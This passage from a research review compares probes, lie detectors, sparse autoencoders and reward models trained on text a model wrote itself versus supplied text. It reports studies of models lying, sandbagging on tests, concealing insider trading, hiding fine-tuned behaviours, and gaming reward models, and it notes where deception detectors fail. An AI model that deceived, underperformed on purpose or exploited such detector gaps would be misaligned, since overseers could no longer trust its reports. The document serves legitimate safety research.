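An observer can judge well whether the sources support a response, because the judgment depends only on text that the observer reads. That text may not reveal the writer's internal state. Suppose two models answer the same question with "The bridge opened in 1894." One gives that year every time, and the other gives a different year in almost every sample. An observer that reads the question and the answer computes the same activations in both cases, so no probe on those activations can identify which writer was uncertain, though a probe on each writer's own activations might. Another model can recover information about the writer's state only if that state affected the wording, for example by producing a hedge.

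An observer may still fail to detect a property of the text if it lacks the necessary knowledge. Obeso and colleagues found that every probe they tested did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that a small model may not know enough to recognise a larger model's correct statements as correct. When the source is in the prompt, as in RAGTruth, the observer needs less prior knowledge.

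Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found both kinds of property in one experiment. They gave models 1,024 image captions and asked them to imagine each scene, without showing them the images. They measured how similar a model's activations were for each pair of captions, and how similar a vision model's representations were for the matching pair of images. Alignment is how closely these two sets of similarities agree.

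When Qwen3-14B read its own text, alignment rose and fell in a regular pattern as the text moved through a general opening, a repeat of the caption, recalled facts and a description of the scene. Averaging the activations over all the generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt tokens. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-7B read each other's text, the pattern disappeared, so the words alone do not produce it.

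The content carried over better, at least in one direction. OLMo-3's activations aligned better with the images when it read Qwen3's text than when it read its own. When Qwen3 read OLMo-3's text, alignment rose at first and then fell. One of OLMo-3's texts wrongly placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario. Wang, Isola and Cheung suggest that later tokens introduced information that conflicted with Qwen3's knowledge. A probe for the content of the scene might therefore transfer, especially if the text is accurate, even if a probe for the writer's phase does not.

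These phases may not be limited to text a model wrote. With Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off, the researchers added "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer. Alignment rose sharply at the phrase, before the answer mentioned anything about the scene. Qwen3 often uses similar wording when it reasons, so the phases may depend on familiar phrases rather than on who wrote the text. If so, OLMo-3's text may lack the phases because it signals the same steps in other words.

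### From supplied statements to honesty tests

A probe can also fail because the meaning of honesty changes between training and use. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on supplied statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among all five. They then tested the probes on existing honesty benchmarks in which a model is encouraged to lie and writes its own responses. The scenarios included insider trading, role-played lies and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probes transferred to most of these benchmarks, though not equally well, so a truth probe trained on supplied statements can still work on text the model writes itself.

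The probes did fail on a new test of sycophantic lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again while posing as an expert who had already stated an answer. A response counted as a lie if the expert's answer was different and the model switched to it, and as honest if the expert stated the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model generated these responses itself, as in the benchmarks where transfer succeeded.

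The probes failed just as badly on a test with supplied text, in which the model was instructed to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then went against what the user wanted, so it counted as a lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored only about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance, as one would expect if the labels had been partly reversed. In these tests, the definition of a lie affected the results more than who wrote the text.

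To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weights of a probe trained on one dataset, w₁, with those of a probe trained on the target dataset, w₂. Their measure uses the covariance Σ of the activations in the target data:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the probes' weights. But it can't replace a test on the model's own text, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on labelled examples from the target data.

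A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including sycophantic lying. So the activations contain a direction that works across these cases, even though training probes on the ordinary supplied statements did not find it. The single probe's training data included labelled examples of the model's own sycophantic answers, so its success does not show that it would detect a kind of lie it was not trained on.

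## Lie detectors and activation readers trained on each kind of text

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Most lie detectors are probes on a model's activations, and training them requires labelled examples of lies. A model's own lies are hard to collect, so researchers often use statements from a dataset or instruct the model to lie.

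### Why a model's own lies are hard to collect

Developers train chat models to be honest, so lies are rare in ordinary output. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, note that it is difficult to get deceptive responses from a model without training it to deceive.

The labels are also uncertain. A judge can check a response against the facts, but this doesn't show whether an error was a lie or a mistake. When GPT-4o judged 200 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it classed 23.5% as deceptive under one set of instructions and 30.0% under another. For the smallest models, around 80% of responses were classed as deceptive, but small models often invent details, so some of these were probably mistakes.

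A model fine-tuned to lie may not actually be lying when it says something false. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may have come to believe the claim or may repeat it by reflex. Showing that the model holds the opposite belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only the lies that some method can already detect.

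Instructing a model to lie produces many examples, but the instruction changes the context in which the model writes. The model is also obeying when it lies on instruction, which may not be true when it lies to hide something. A probe trained on such examples could learn to detect the instruction or the obedience instead of the lie.

### Training on contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on two datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. Cooney and colleagues describe how to build the first kind of probe:

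1. Place statements from a dataset of true and false facts after an instruction to be honest or deceptive.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement.
3. Train a linear classifier on one layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens.
4. To score a new response, average the classifier's output over its tokens.

The probes are trained on supplied text, with labels that come from the instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested them in settings where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct itself behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probes had an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999, and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers still considered this not enough for a robust defence.

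The catch rate depends heavily on how one sets the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across responses, although the original paper described averaging over each response first. After they corrected this, the catch rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

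They then tested the method on lies by 31 open-weight models. Each model answered trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged honesty or lying, and the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so 0.5 is chance.)

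For comparison, they trained a new probe on the models' own conversations. After the model lied or told the truth, they asked it whether its last message was a lie, and the probe read the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer. This probe had a median of 0.82. Training on the model's own text therefore gave no clear advantage on prompted lies, although the two probes also differ in where they read the activations.

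Both did worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy on lies the original models were prompted to tell and on lies told by the fine-tuned versions.

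| Probe | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on supplied statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Trained on the model's own answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both probes had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so the difference in the last column probably comes from the thresholds. The models wrote all these lies themselves, so the drop wasn't caused by switching from supplied text to the model's own.

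To find the cause, the researchers prompted an unmodified Qwen model to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The probe trained on supplied statements again scored at chance (0.50), while the other reached 0.85. The first probe evidently fails on this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it, but the second fails only after fine-tuning.

### What probes learn besides lying

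von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on falsehoods that models wrote while playing a character. They gave three models the roles of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered about 1,500 questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. Earlier work by Sturgeon and colleagues had supplied such claims in the user's turn, which left open whether the model would make them itself.

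In this dataset, every false answer follows a character's system prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers also made a version with both answers prefilled after the character's prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version.

This control also changes which answers are on-policy. The false answer is now in the context where the model wrote it, while the true answer comes from another context and is less likely after the character's prompt. A probe that responds to likelihood would therefore tend to score the two the wrong way round. von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests to separate truth from other properties:

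- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

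Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three and had the best overall results. Separating truth from compliance in the training data seems to help, and this is easier to do with supplied text than with text the model writes freely.

Whether the other probes were wrong about the characters depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. Cooney and colleagues caution that a role may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying. The compliance test avoids this dispute because it involves brackets, which don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

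### Crossing the detector's training text with the text it is used on

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared supplied and self-written text directly. They studied a training method in which a lie detector decides who reviews a model's responses. Responses that pass the detector go to a cheap reviewer, whom plausible lies can fool, and flagged responses go to a more reliable one. The reviews train a reward model, which then guides further training. The detector is a linear probe that reads the middle layer at the last token of the response.

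The supplied data came from DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 scenarios in which an assistant holds sensitive information. In one scenario, new irrigation equipment has raised a farm's efficiency by 10%, far less than the manufacturer claimed, and a user asks how well it works. Each scenario has a truthful and a deceptive response that people or frontier models wrote in advance.

The researchers had the model write its own responses to the same scenarios, often adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" when they wanted a lie. GPT-4o-mini judged each response against the original prompt. The researchers discarded refusals and unfinished or ambiguous responses, and tried up to ten more times if they didn't yet have both a truthful and a deceptive response. About 90% of the scenarios yielded a pair.

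The researchers say this data is not strictly on-policy because of the instructions and the selection. The instruction is in the prompt only while the model writes the lie. The detector later reads the lie after the original prompt, without the instruction, so the lie is off-policy in that context.

The researchers trained the detector on either supplied or self-written responses. The task data, which the detector screens and the model then trains on, was also either supplied or self-written. They ran all four combinations with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They set the detector's threshold to catch a chosen share of the lies, from about 60% to 99%, and recorded the false-alarm rate, the share of truthful responses that the detector flagged.

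| Detector trained on | Task data | False alarms at 8B | False alarms at 70B | Deception after training, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Supplied | Lowest | Lowest | Lower |
| Supplied | Own | Highest, over half at high catch rates | Highest | Higher |
| Own | Supplied | In between | Nearly as high as the worst | Lower |
| Own | Own | In between | Low, close to the best up to a 90% catch rate | Higher |

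Training and testing on supplied text also gave the highest AUC. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that supplied responses are easier to classify because they are shorter and contain fewer lapses in following instructions. Their labels may also be more accurate, since the supplied responses were written to be truthful or deceptive, while a judge had to label the model's own responses.

The researchers used different scaling and regularisation for the detector trained on supplied responses, so a comparison between detectors could partly reflect the fitting method. Comparing the same detector on both kinds of task data avoids this problem. The detector trained on supplied text had many more false alarms on the model's own text than on supplied text. At 70B, the detector trained on the model's own text showed the reverse pattern. False alarms therefore increased when the training and test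 text didn't match, whichever kind the detector was trained on, and self-written training data was not better in itself.

Training and test data can differ in ways other than authorship. Detectors trained on MASK, another dataset of supplied lies, also produced more false alarms on DolusChat. For Qwen models, the false-alarm rate exceeded 30% when the detectors caught 90% of lies. A developer who switches to training data written by the model itself could have the same problem if the data covers the wrong kind of lie.

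The final rate of undetected deception depended much less on the detector. At 70B, the differences between the four combinations were mostly within noise. At 8B, the rate was lower with supplied task data whichever detector the researchers used, so the responses used to train the model seem to have mattered more than those used to train the detector. One reason the detector mattered less is that the researchers fixed the catch rate in advance, and even a poor detector can catch 99% of lies if it also flags enough truthful responses.

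Training also changes the model whose lies the detector must catch, but the detector scored every response using the original model's activations, even when the trained model wrote the response. To check whether this mattered, the researchers trained a new probe on the trained model's activations in the standard setup. The rate of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between runs.

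### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are lies. A detector that catches 99% of lies and has a 50% false-alarm rate flags 99 lies and 450 truthful responses, so only 18% of its flags are correct. When all the text was supplied, models above 1 billion parameters had false-alarm rates below 3% at a 90% catch rate. At a 3% false-alarm rate, such a detector would flag 90 lies and 27 truthful responses, so 77% of its flags would be correct.

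The result also depends on how common lies are. Every comparison in the training data pairs a truthful response with a deceptive one, so half the responses are lies. At that proportion, even a 50% false-alarm rate leaves two thirds of the flags correct. If only 1% of responses are lies, as might be true of a model in ordinary use, the same rate leaves about 2% of them correct.

In the training method that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied, false alarms mainly waste the more reliable reviewer's time. They also tried a version that skips the review and penalises every flagged response, including truthful ones. Even when a detector trained on MASK had a false-alarm rate of about 50%, this version produced about as little undetected deception as the standard method. False alarms would matter more to a company that used the same detector to monitor a deployed model, because someone would have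 to read the 549 flagged responses.

### Lies that nobody asked for

The models told some of the lies in the self-written data without being instructed to deceive. In the test data, these lies made up 271 of the 8B model's 2,979 deceptive responses and 122 of the 70B model's 2,928, though elsewhere the paper gives the unprompted share as 27% to 29%. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often the detector gave a lie a higher score than the truthful response to the same scenario.

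| Model | Detector trained on | Score on unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | Supplied text | 0.54 |
| 8B | Own text | 0.61 |
| 70B | Supplied text | 0.53 |
| 70B | Own text | 0.72 |

For instructed lies, the score was between 0.90 and 1.00. The detectors' overall results on self-written text therefore mostly reflect performance on instructed lies. Training on the model's own text seems to help with unprompted lies, especially at 70B, although the 70B result is based on only 122 lies. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9% of unprompted lies at 8B and 2% at 70B.

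Unprompted lies tend to be subtle, and some responses labeled as lies may not be lies. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system whether donation shipments are safe. In both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" response, the system tells him that explosive devices passed through undetected, and the detector gives both responses a score of 0.09. If the judge's labels are close to arbitrary in such cases, even a perfect detector would score near chance. So these results don't show how well a probe would detect a clear, unprompted lie.

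### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer in plain language when asked about another model's activations, such as why that other model is about to change its approach to a problem. The original method combined three training tasks: answering questions about a prompt, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the text before or after a given set of activations. The text for the prediction task came from the web.

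Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replaced the web text with reasoning written by the model under study. They expected this to help because the oracle can predict the next part of a web page from the earlier text alone, without learning much about the model's thinking. Researchers also mostly want to use oracles on text the model wrote. Bauer and colleagues separately replaced the question-answering data. The scores below come from their own benchmark and are adjusted for chance.

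| Training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.244 |
| Model's own reasoning in place of web text | 0.274 |
| New question-answering data | 0.310 |
| All changes combined | 0.435 |

Self-written text added 0.030, less than half the 0.066 added by the new questions. Reading activations at a better layer added about as much as self-written text (0.025), and reading five adjacent layers added 0.05.

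However, the new questions also used the model's own text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose where to split each chain of thought and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The old questions were about details in a user's prompt. The larger gain may therefore come partly from self-written text and partly from better questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The smaller gain is also hard to attribute, because replacing web pages with reasoning, much of it mathematical, changes the subject and style as well as the author.

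An oracle can also score well by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and answering from that, as any reader could. One part of the benchmark checks for this by presenting the same words after different contexts and testing whether the oracle's answers change. Bauer and colleagues report that their changes, taken together, significantly improved scores on this part. They caution that oracles still hallucinate often and that the language models used as judges are unreliable on open-ended answers.

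### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also usually train sparse autoencoders on supplied text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can recognise. The autoencoder learns its dictionary from examples, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce quite different dictionaries.

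Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested whether a model's own text makes the dictionaries more consistent. They had each model write with no prompt and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations from about 100 million tokens of this text. They repeated the training with a different random start, paired the features of the two dictionaries, and counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. The table gives the proportion of shared features for two Pythia base models.

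| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| The other Pythia model's text | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Alpaca instructions | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| FLAN instructions | 0.61 | 0.13 |

For the larger model, its own text gave the most consistent dictionary, ahead even of text from a smaller model with the same training data, but for the smaller model, its own text was no better than the Alpaca instructions.

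The model's own text had no such advantage over web text. In five other models, from GPT-2 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it never gave the most consistent dictionary, and in four it gave the least consistent. Cho, Oh and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned in pretraining, and that a larger sample of the models' own writing might cover more of it. Web text may therefore suit these models well even though they didn't write it.

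Two dictionaries can be consistent with each other and still describe the model badly. On measures other than consistency, the autoencoders trained on self-written text did better than those trained on web text. Their features were more useful for classifying text, and in five of seven models, fewer features responded frequently to random strings of tokens. The difference could be larger for chat models, whose output is much less like web text, but the experiments with instruction data used only base models.

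## Comparing internal states on identical text

Researchers often want to know whether changing the prompt alters a model's internal state. If the model writes its own text after each version of the prompt, the texts will differ, and so will the activations, because they depend on every token the model has read. Researchers can avoid this by having the model read the same supplied text after each version. This is the clearest advantage of supplied text, because it rules out differences in the text as an explanation for differences in the activations.

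### Two prompts and one continuation

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested how long a model's activations continue to reflect its prompt by placing the same human-written passage after two different prompts. Since only the prompts differ, any difference in activations must come from them.

In small Pythia and Qwen models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, the difference at token 1,024 is about a twelfth of the difference at token 16. Replacing a whole sentence had a larger initial effect than replacing one word, but the two effects faded at about the same rate.

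The prompt can still affect what the model writes. A French prompt may lead to a French reply, and the French words already in the reply keep the rest in French. Xiang found that the prompt's language could still be identified from freely generated text, even though its trace in the activations faded on a shared passage. Measuring on a shared passage omits influence that passes through the model's own choice of words, as do attribution scores for a fixed answer. The trace may also fade at a different rate on self-written text, since α in trained models depended on which passage followed the prompt.

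### Contrastive teacher forcing

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a representation of a harmful speaker that exists before any such fine-tuning. The method, contrastive teacher forcing, has three steps:

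1. Have the model answer a question under a neutral system prompt that describes no speaker.
2. Run the model over that answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes a dangerously reckless writer and once after one that describes a carefully cautious writer.
3. Average the activations over the answer's tokens in each run, and subtract.

For an answer y and system prompts s⁺ and s⁻, the result in each layer is

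δ = h̄(s⁺, y) − h̄(s⁻, y),

where h̄ is the average activation. Nadaf compared a hash of the token sequence, a short code that changes if any token does, to confirm that both runs used exactly the same answer. The difference therefore can't come from the answer's topic, length or wording. Although the model wrote the answer, it is off-policy in both runs because the model wrote it under a third prompt.

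The study used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). Each question in a domain had a differently worded pair of descriptions, which reduces the influence of any one phrase. Across 24 layers, this gave 288 difference vectors per domain, and Nadaf reduced each domain's vectors to four main directions. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space, the domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

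A fixed answer rules out differences in the text's style, but a description of a reckless writer could still make the model represent a different style. Nadaf therefore repeated the procedure with contrasts such as formal and casual writing. The style directions were even more similar across domains, with a similarity of 0.801. But the persona directions shared across domains overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182, so most of the persona representation lies outside the style representation.

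Nadaf notes that the system prompts still differ in content and length, so the comparison isn't fully matched. Nadaf also notes that a difference in activations doesn't show that the model would act on the description.

The same answer can also be more likely after one description than after the other. A cautious answer would probably be more surprising after a description of a reckless writer, and models represent surprise in their activations, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found. Part of δ could therefore reflect how well the answer fits the description. Repeating the procedure with a reckless answer would help test this, because that answer would instead fit the cautious description poorly.

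### Predictions along a fixed answer

Researchers can also use a fixed text to measure how a change inside the model affects its predictions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason in a series of internal vectors instead of words. Because these models have no written steps to edit, the researchers set one vector to zero, let the model recompute what followed, and measured how much its predictions for the correct answer changed at a later step.

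For a correct answer with tokens a₁ to a_L, the influence of step t on step s is

W(t, s) = (1/L) × Σ D_KL[ p_base(· | a₁, …, a_(ℓ−1)) ‖ p_alt(· | a₁, …, a_(ℓ−1)) ],

where the sum runs over ℓ = 1 to L. Here p_base is the model's prediction at step s without the intervention, and p_alt is its prediction after the intervention at step t. The researchers averaged this value over the test questions to fill in one cell of an influence matrix.

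Suppose the correct answer is 42, written as the tokens "4" and "2", and the model considers only one alternative at each position.

| Token | Baseline probability | Probability after the intervention | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.226 |
| "2", after "4" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.092 |

The influence is the average of the two divergences, or about 0.16 nats.

Li and colleagues chose a fixed answer so that random variation in sampled output would not affect the measurement. They note that this makes the score more stable, especially when answers are short or vary a lot between samples. With sampled answers, one run might also begin with "4" and the other with "7", and their predictions for the second token would then differ partly because their first tokens differed.

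The influence score doesn't measure how often the answer changes. In the example, greedy decoding gives 42 both times despite the influence of 0.16. If a token's probability fell from 0.51 to 0.49, greedy decoding would choose the alternative, but the divergence would be less than 0.001. The researchers measured changed answers separately, by zeroing each step and letting the model produce its answer. In several models, 10% to 20% or more of the answers changed on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with mostly below 10% on CommonsenseQA.

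The correct answer may also be one that the model rarely gives. Zeroing a vector can put the model into a state unlike any it normally reaches, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Two measurements that both avoid sampled text can still disagree, so the result depends on what researchers read from the model. For one test, researchers selected yes-or-no questions on which repeated samples from the same model gave both answers. When they scored "yes" and "no" as fixed answers at each reasoning step, the model strongly favoured one answer early on. But a probe on the model's internal vectors found substantial support for both answers until the last step.

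### Letting each condition write its own text

The alternative is to have the model write a separate response under each system prompt and subtract one set of average activations from the other. *Persona Matters* (2026) does this for seven traits relevant to education. The model answers 20 questions under prompts that encourage a trait and prompts that encourage its opposite, and GPT-4.1-mini removes responses that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a similar method, with five system prompts for each side and sampled responses of up to 256 tokens.

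The model displays the trait as it writes, so these activations come from the behaviour that researchers want to study. But the responses can also differ in topic, length and style. The difference between conditions has two parts:

h̄(s⁺, y⁺) − h̄(s⁻, y⁻) = [h̄(s⁺, y⁺) − h̄(s⁻, y⁺)] + [h̄(s⁻, y⁺) − h̄(s⁻, y⁻)].

The first part changes only the prompt, and the second changes only the text. For illustration, suppose the average activation along some direction has these values:

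| System prompt | Reckless response | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 5 | 3 |
| Cautious | 4 | 1 |

The difference when each prompt has its own response is 5 − 1 = 4. Changing the prompt on the reckless response accounts for 1 of this, and changing the response under the cautious prompt accounts for the other 3. On the cautious response, however, changing the prompt has an effect of 2. The effect of a prompt on fixed text can therefore depend on which text the researcher fixes. Running the model on all four combinations of prompt and response would show how much it does.

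Some differences between the texts are part of the effect being measured. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), models with a persona wrote systematically longer responses and followed instructions less well. The paper treats length as a mediator rather than a confound because the persona causes the extra length. An estimate of the persona's total effect on users should therefore include the length difference. That difference explained little of the decline in instruction-following, as the odds ratio for the persona was 0.124 without adjusting for length and 0.127 with the adjustment. For a direction meant to represent recklessness, however, length would be a confound.

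*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) keeps the separate responses but tries to remove some of their differences. It matches each token's activation in one set of responses with the most similar activation in the other set, then subtracts the match. This is meant to cancel the part that represents the token itself and leave the part that represents its context. However, the matched tokens may differ, and matching by similarity may also cancel part of the difference the researcher is looking for.

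When researchers hold the response fixed and vary the prompt, they can conclude that the prompt changes how the model processes those words. They can also compare separate responses to describe how the model's states differ between two kinds of behaviour, but they then need further tests to show that the difference represents the trait rather than the wording that comes with it.

### Separating the effect of the words from the effect of the state

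Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used both on-policy and off-policy text. They had a model write about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. While it wrote about one of them, they steered its activations towards a positive or negative emotional state. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

Steering could affect the choice through the words the model had written or through the state stored in its cache. To separate the two, the researchers had the model reread the same conversation without steering. The preference that remained came from the words, and any additional preference with the original cache came from the stored state. Both contributed in OLMo-2-32B.

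The effect of the stored state might still have depended on the unusual text that steering produced. In a second experiment, the model wrote all the passages without steering, and the researchers steered it only while it reread those about one zone. The stored state again affected the choice. Across the seven models tested, text written with and without steering gave similar estimates. The estimates differed detectably in three models, by only 11% to 16% of the effect. Holding the text fixed was still necessary to show that the words alone could not explain the effect.

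### Checking a direction in free generation

A direction found on fixed text may have no effect on behaviour. To test this, researchers can add it to the model's activations, or remove it, and examine what the model writes. Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original Qwen model at five strengths. The share of responses that a judge model classed as misaligned rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% remained coherent. A random direction of the same size produced no misaligned responses at these strengths.

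In the reverse test, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The model then wrote its answers without intervention. The rate of misaligned responses was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% after fine-tuning with the same number of random directions removed. Removing the persona directions only while the model wrote its answers, after ordinary fine-tuning, reduced misalignment by about 36%.

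These results show that the directions can affect free generation, but not that they represent only misalignment. Removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the risky financial advice, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. The random directions probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, so the removal test is less specific than the near-identical rates of 27.7% and 27.5% suggest.

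Other directions fail this kind of check. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of finding a direction for risk-taking in four models. Directions based on descriptions of personality changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed choices in gambling-like tasks in none of 40. One method for finding these directions averaged activations over the model's own responses, so using the model's own text was not enough to find a direction that affected behaviour.

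Directions based on task instructions did affect choices, but much of the effect came from incidental content. For example, an instruction to take risks in a card game may mention flipping as many cards as possible, so the direction can represent a preference for large quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. Holding the response fixed would not have prevented this, because the cue is in the prompt. The study measured choices from the probabilities of possible answers, so it does not show how these directions would affect longer generated text.

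Even a reliable difference on fixed text may not appear in generated answers. Nadaf also measured how much more probability a model gave to a fixed misaligned answer than to a fixed aligned one. This score can detect small changes in a model that almost never writes misaligned answers. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code raised the score more than the first step on the same code presented as educational material. However, full fine-tuning on the insecure code led to a smaller share of misaligned generated answers (1.8% to 5.2%) than full fine-tuning on the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%). The two results come from different points in training, so the type of measurement may not be the only reason they differ.

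## Reward models tested on fixed responses

A reward model scores text that another model wrote, so it is natural to test it on supplied responses. The test is informative if those responses resemble the ones the reward model will score in use, which come from the policy, the model that developers want to improve. This resemblance is hard to arrange when developers train the policy on the scores, because training changes what the policy writes.

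### How developers train and test a reward model

Developers usually start from a language model and replace its next-token prediction with a single score. The training data pairs a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response y₁ beats y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

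Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the preferred response. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31.

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score. RewardBench, the first widely used one, consists of pairs of responses, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has one correct and three incorrect responses for most prompts, which lowers the guessing score to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and the responses come from 20 models and some human writers. Every reward model scores the same responses.

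For part of the benchmark's factuality domain, the researchers instructed models to make subtle mistakes. Reward models scored lowest when all the incorrect responses contained natural errors instead. Hallucination probes show a similar gap between edited and natural errors.

### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. The reward model can pick a response only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so selection can make a response at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

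Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The policy that maximises the result is

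π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose 5% of a policy's responses have a flaw, and the reward model wrongly scores these responses above all others. Best-of-16 then selects a flawed response whenever at least one of the 16 has the flaw, which happens 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). In reinforcement learning, if the flaw adds one point and responses otherwise score the same, the share of flawed responses rises from 5% to 28% when β is 0.5, and to 89% when β is 0.2. A fixed test set may contain no response with this flaw, in which case the reward model's accuracy on that set would not measure this error.

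Researchers use the term overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the trained policy may favour responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using the reward model's error on its own training distribution and a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution.

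A reward model's average error can be much larger on the policy's responses than on its training data. If 0.1% of the training responses have a flaw that the reward model overrates by two points, its average error from this flaw is 0.002 points on the training data. If the policy learns to write the flaw in half its responses, the average error from the flaw across all the policy's responses is one point, which is 500 times as large.

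### Three meanings of "on-policy"
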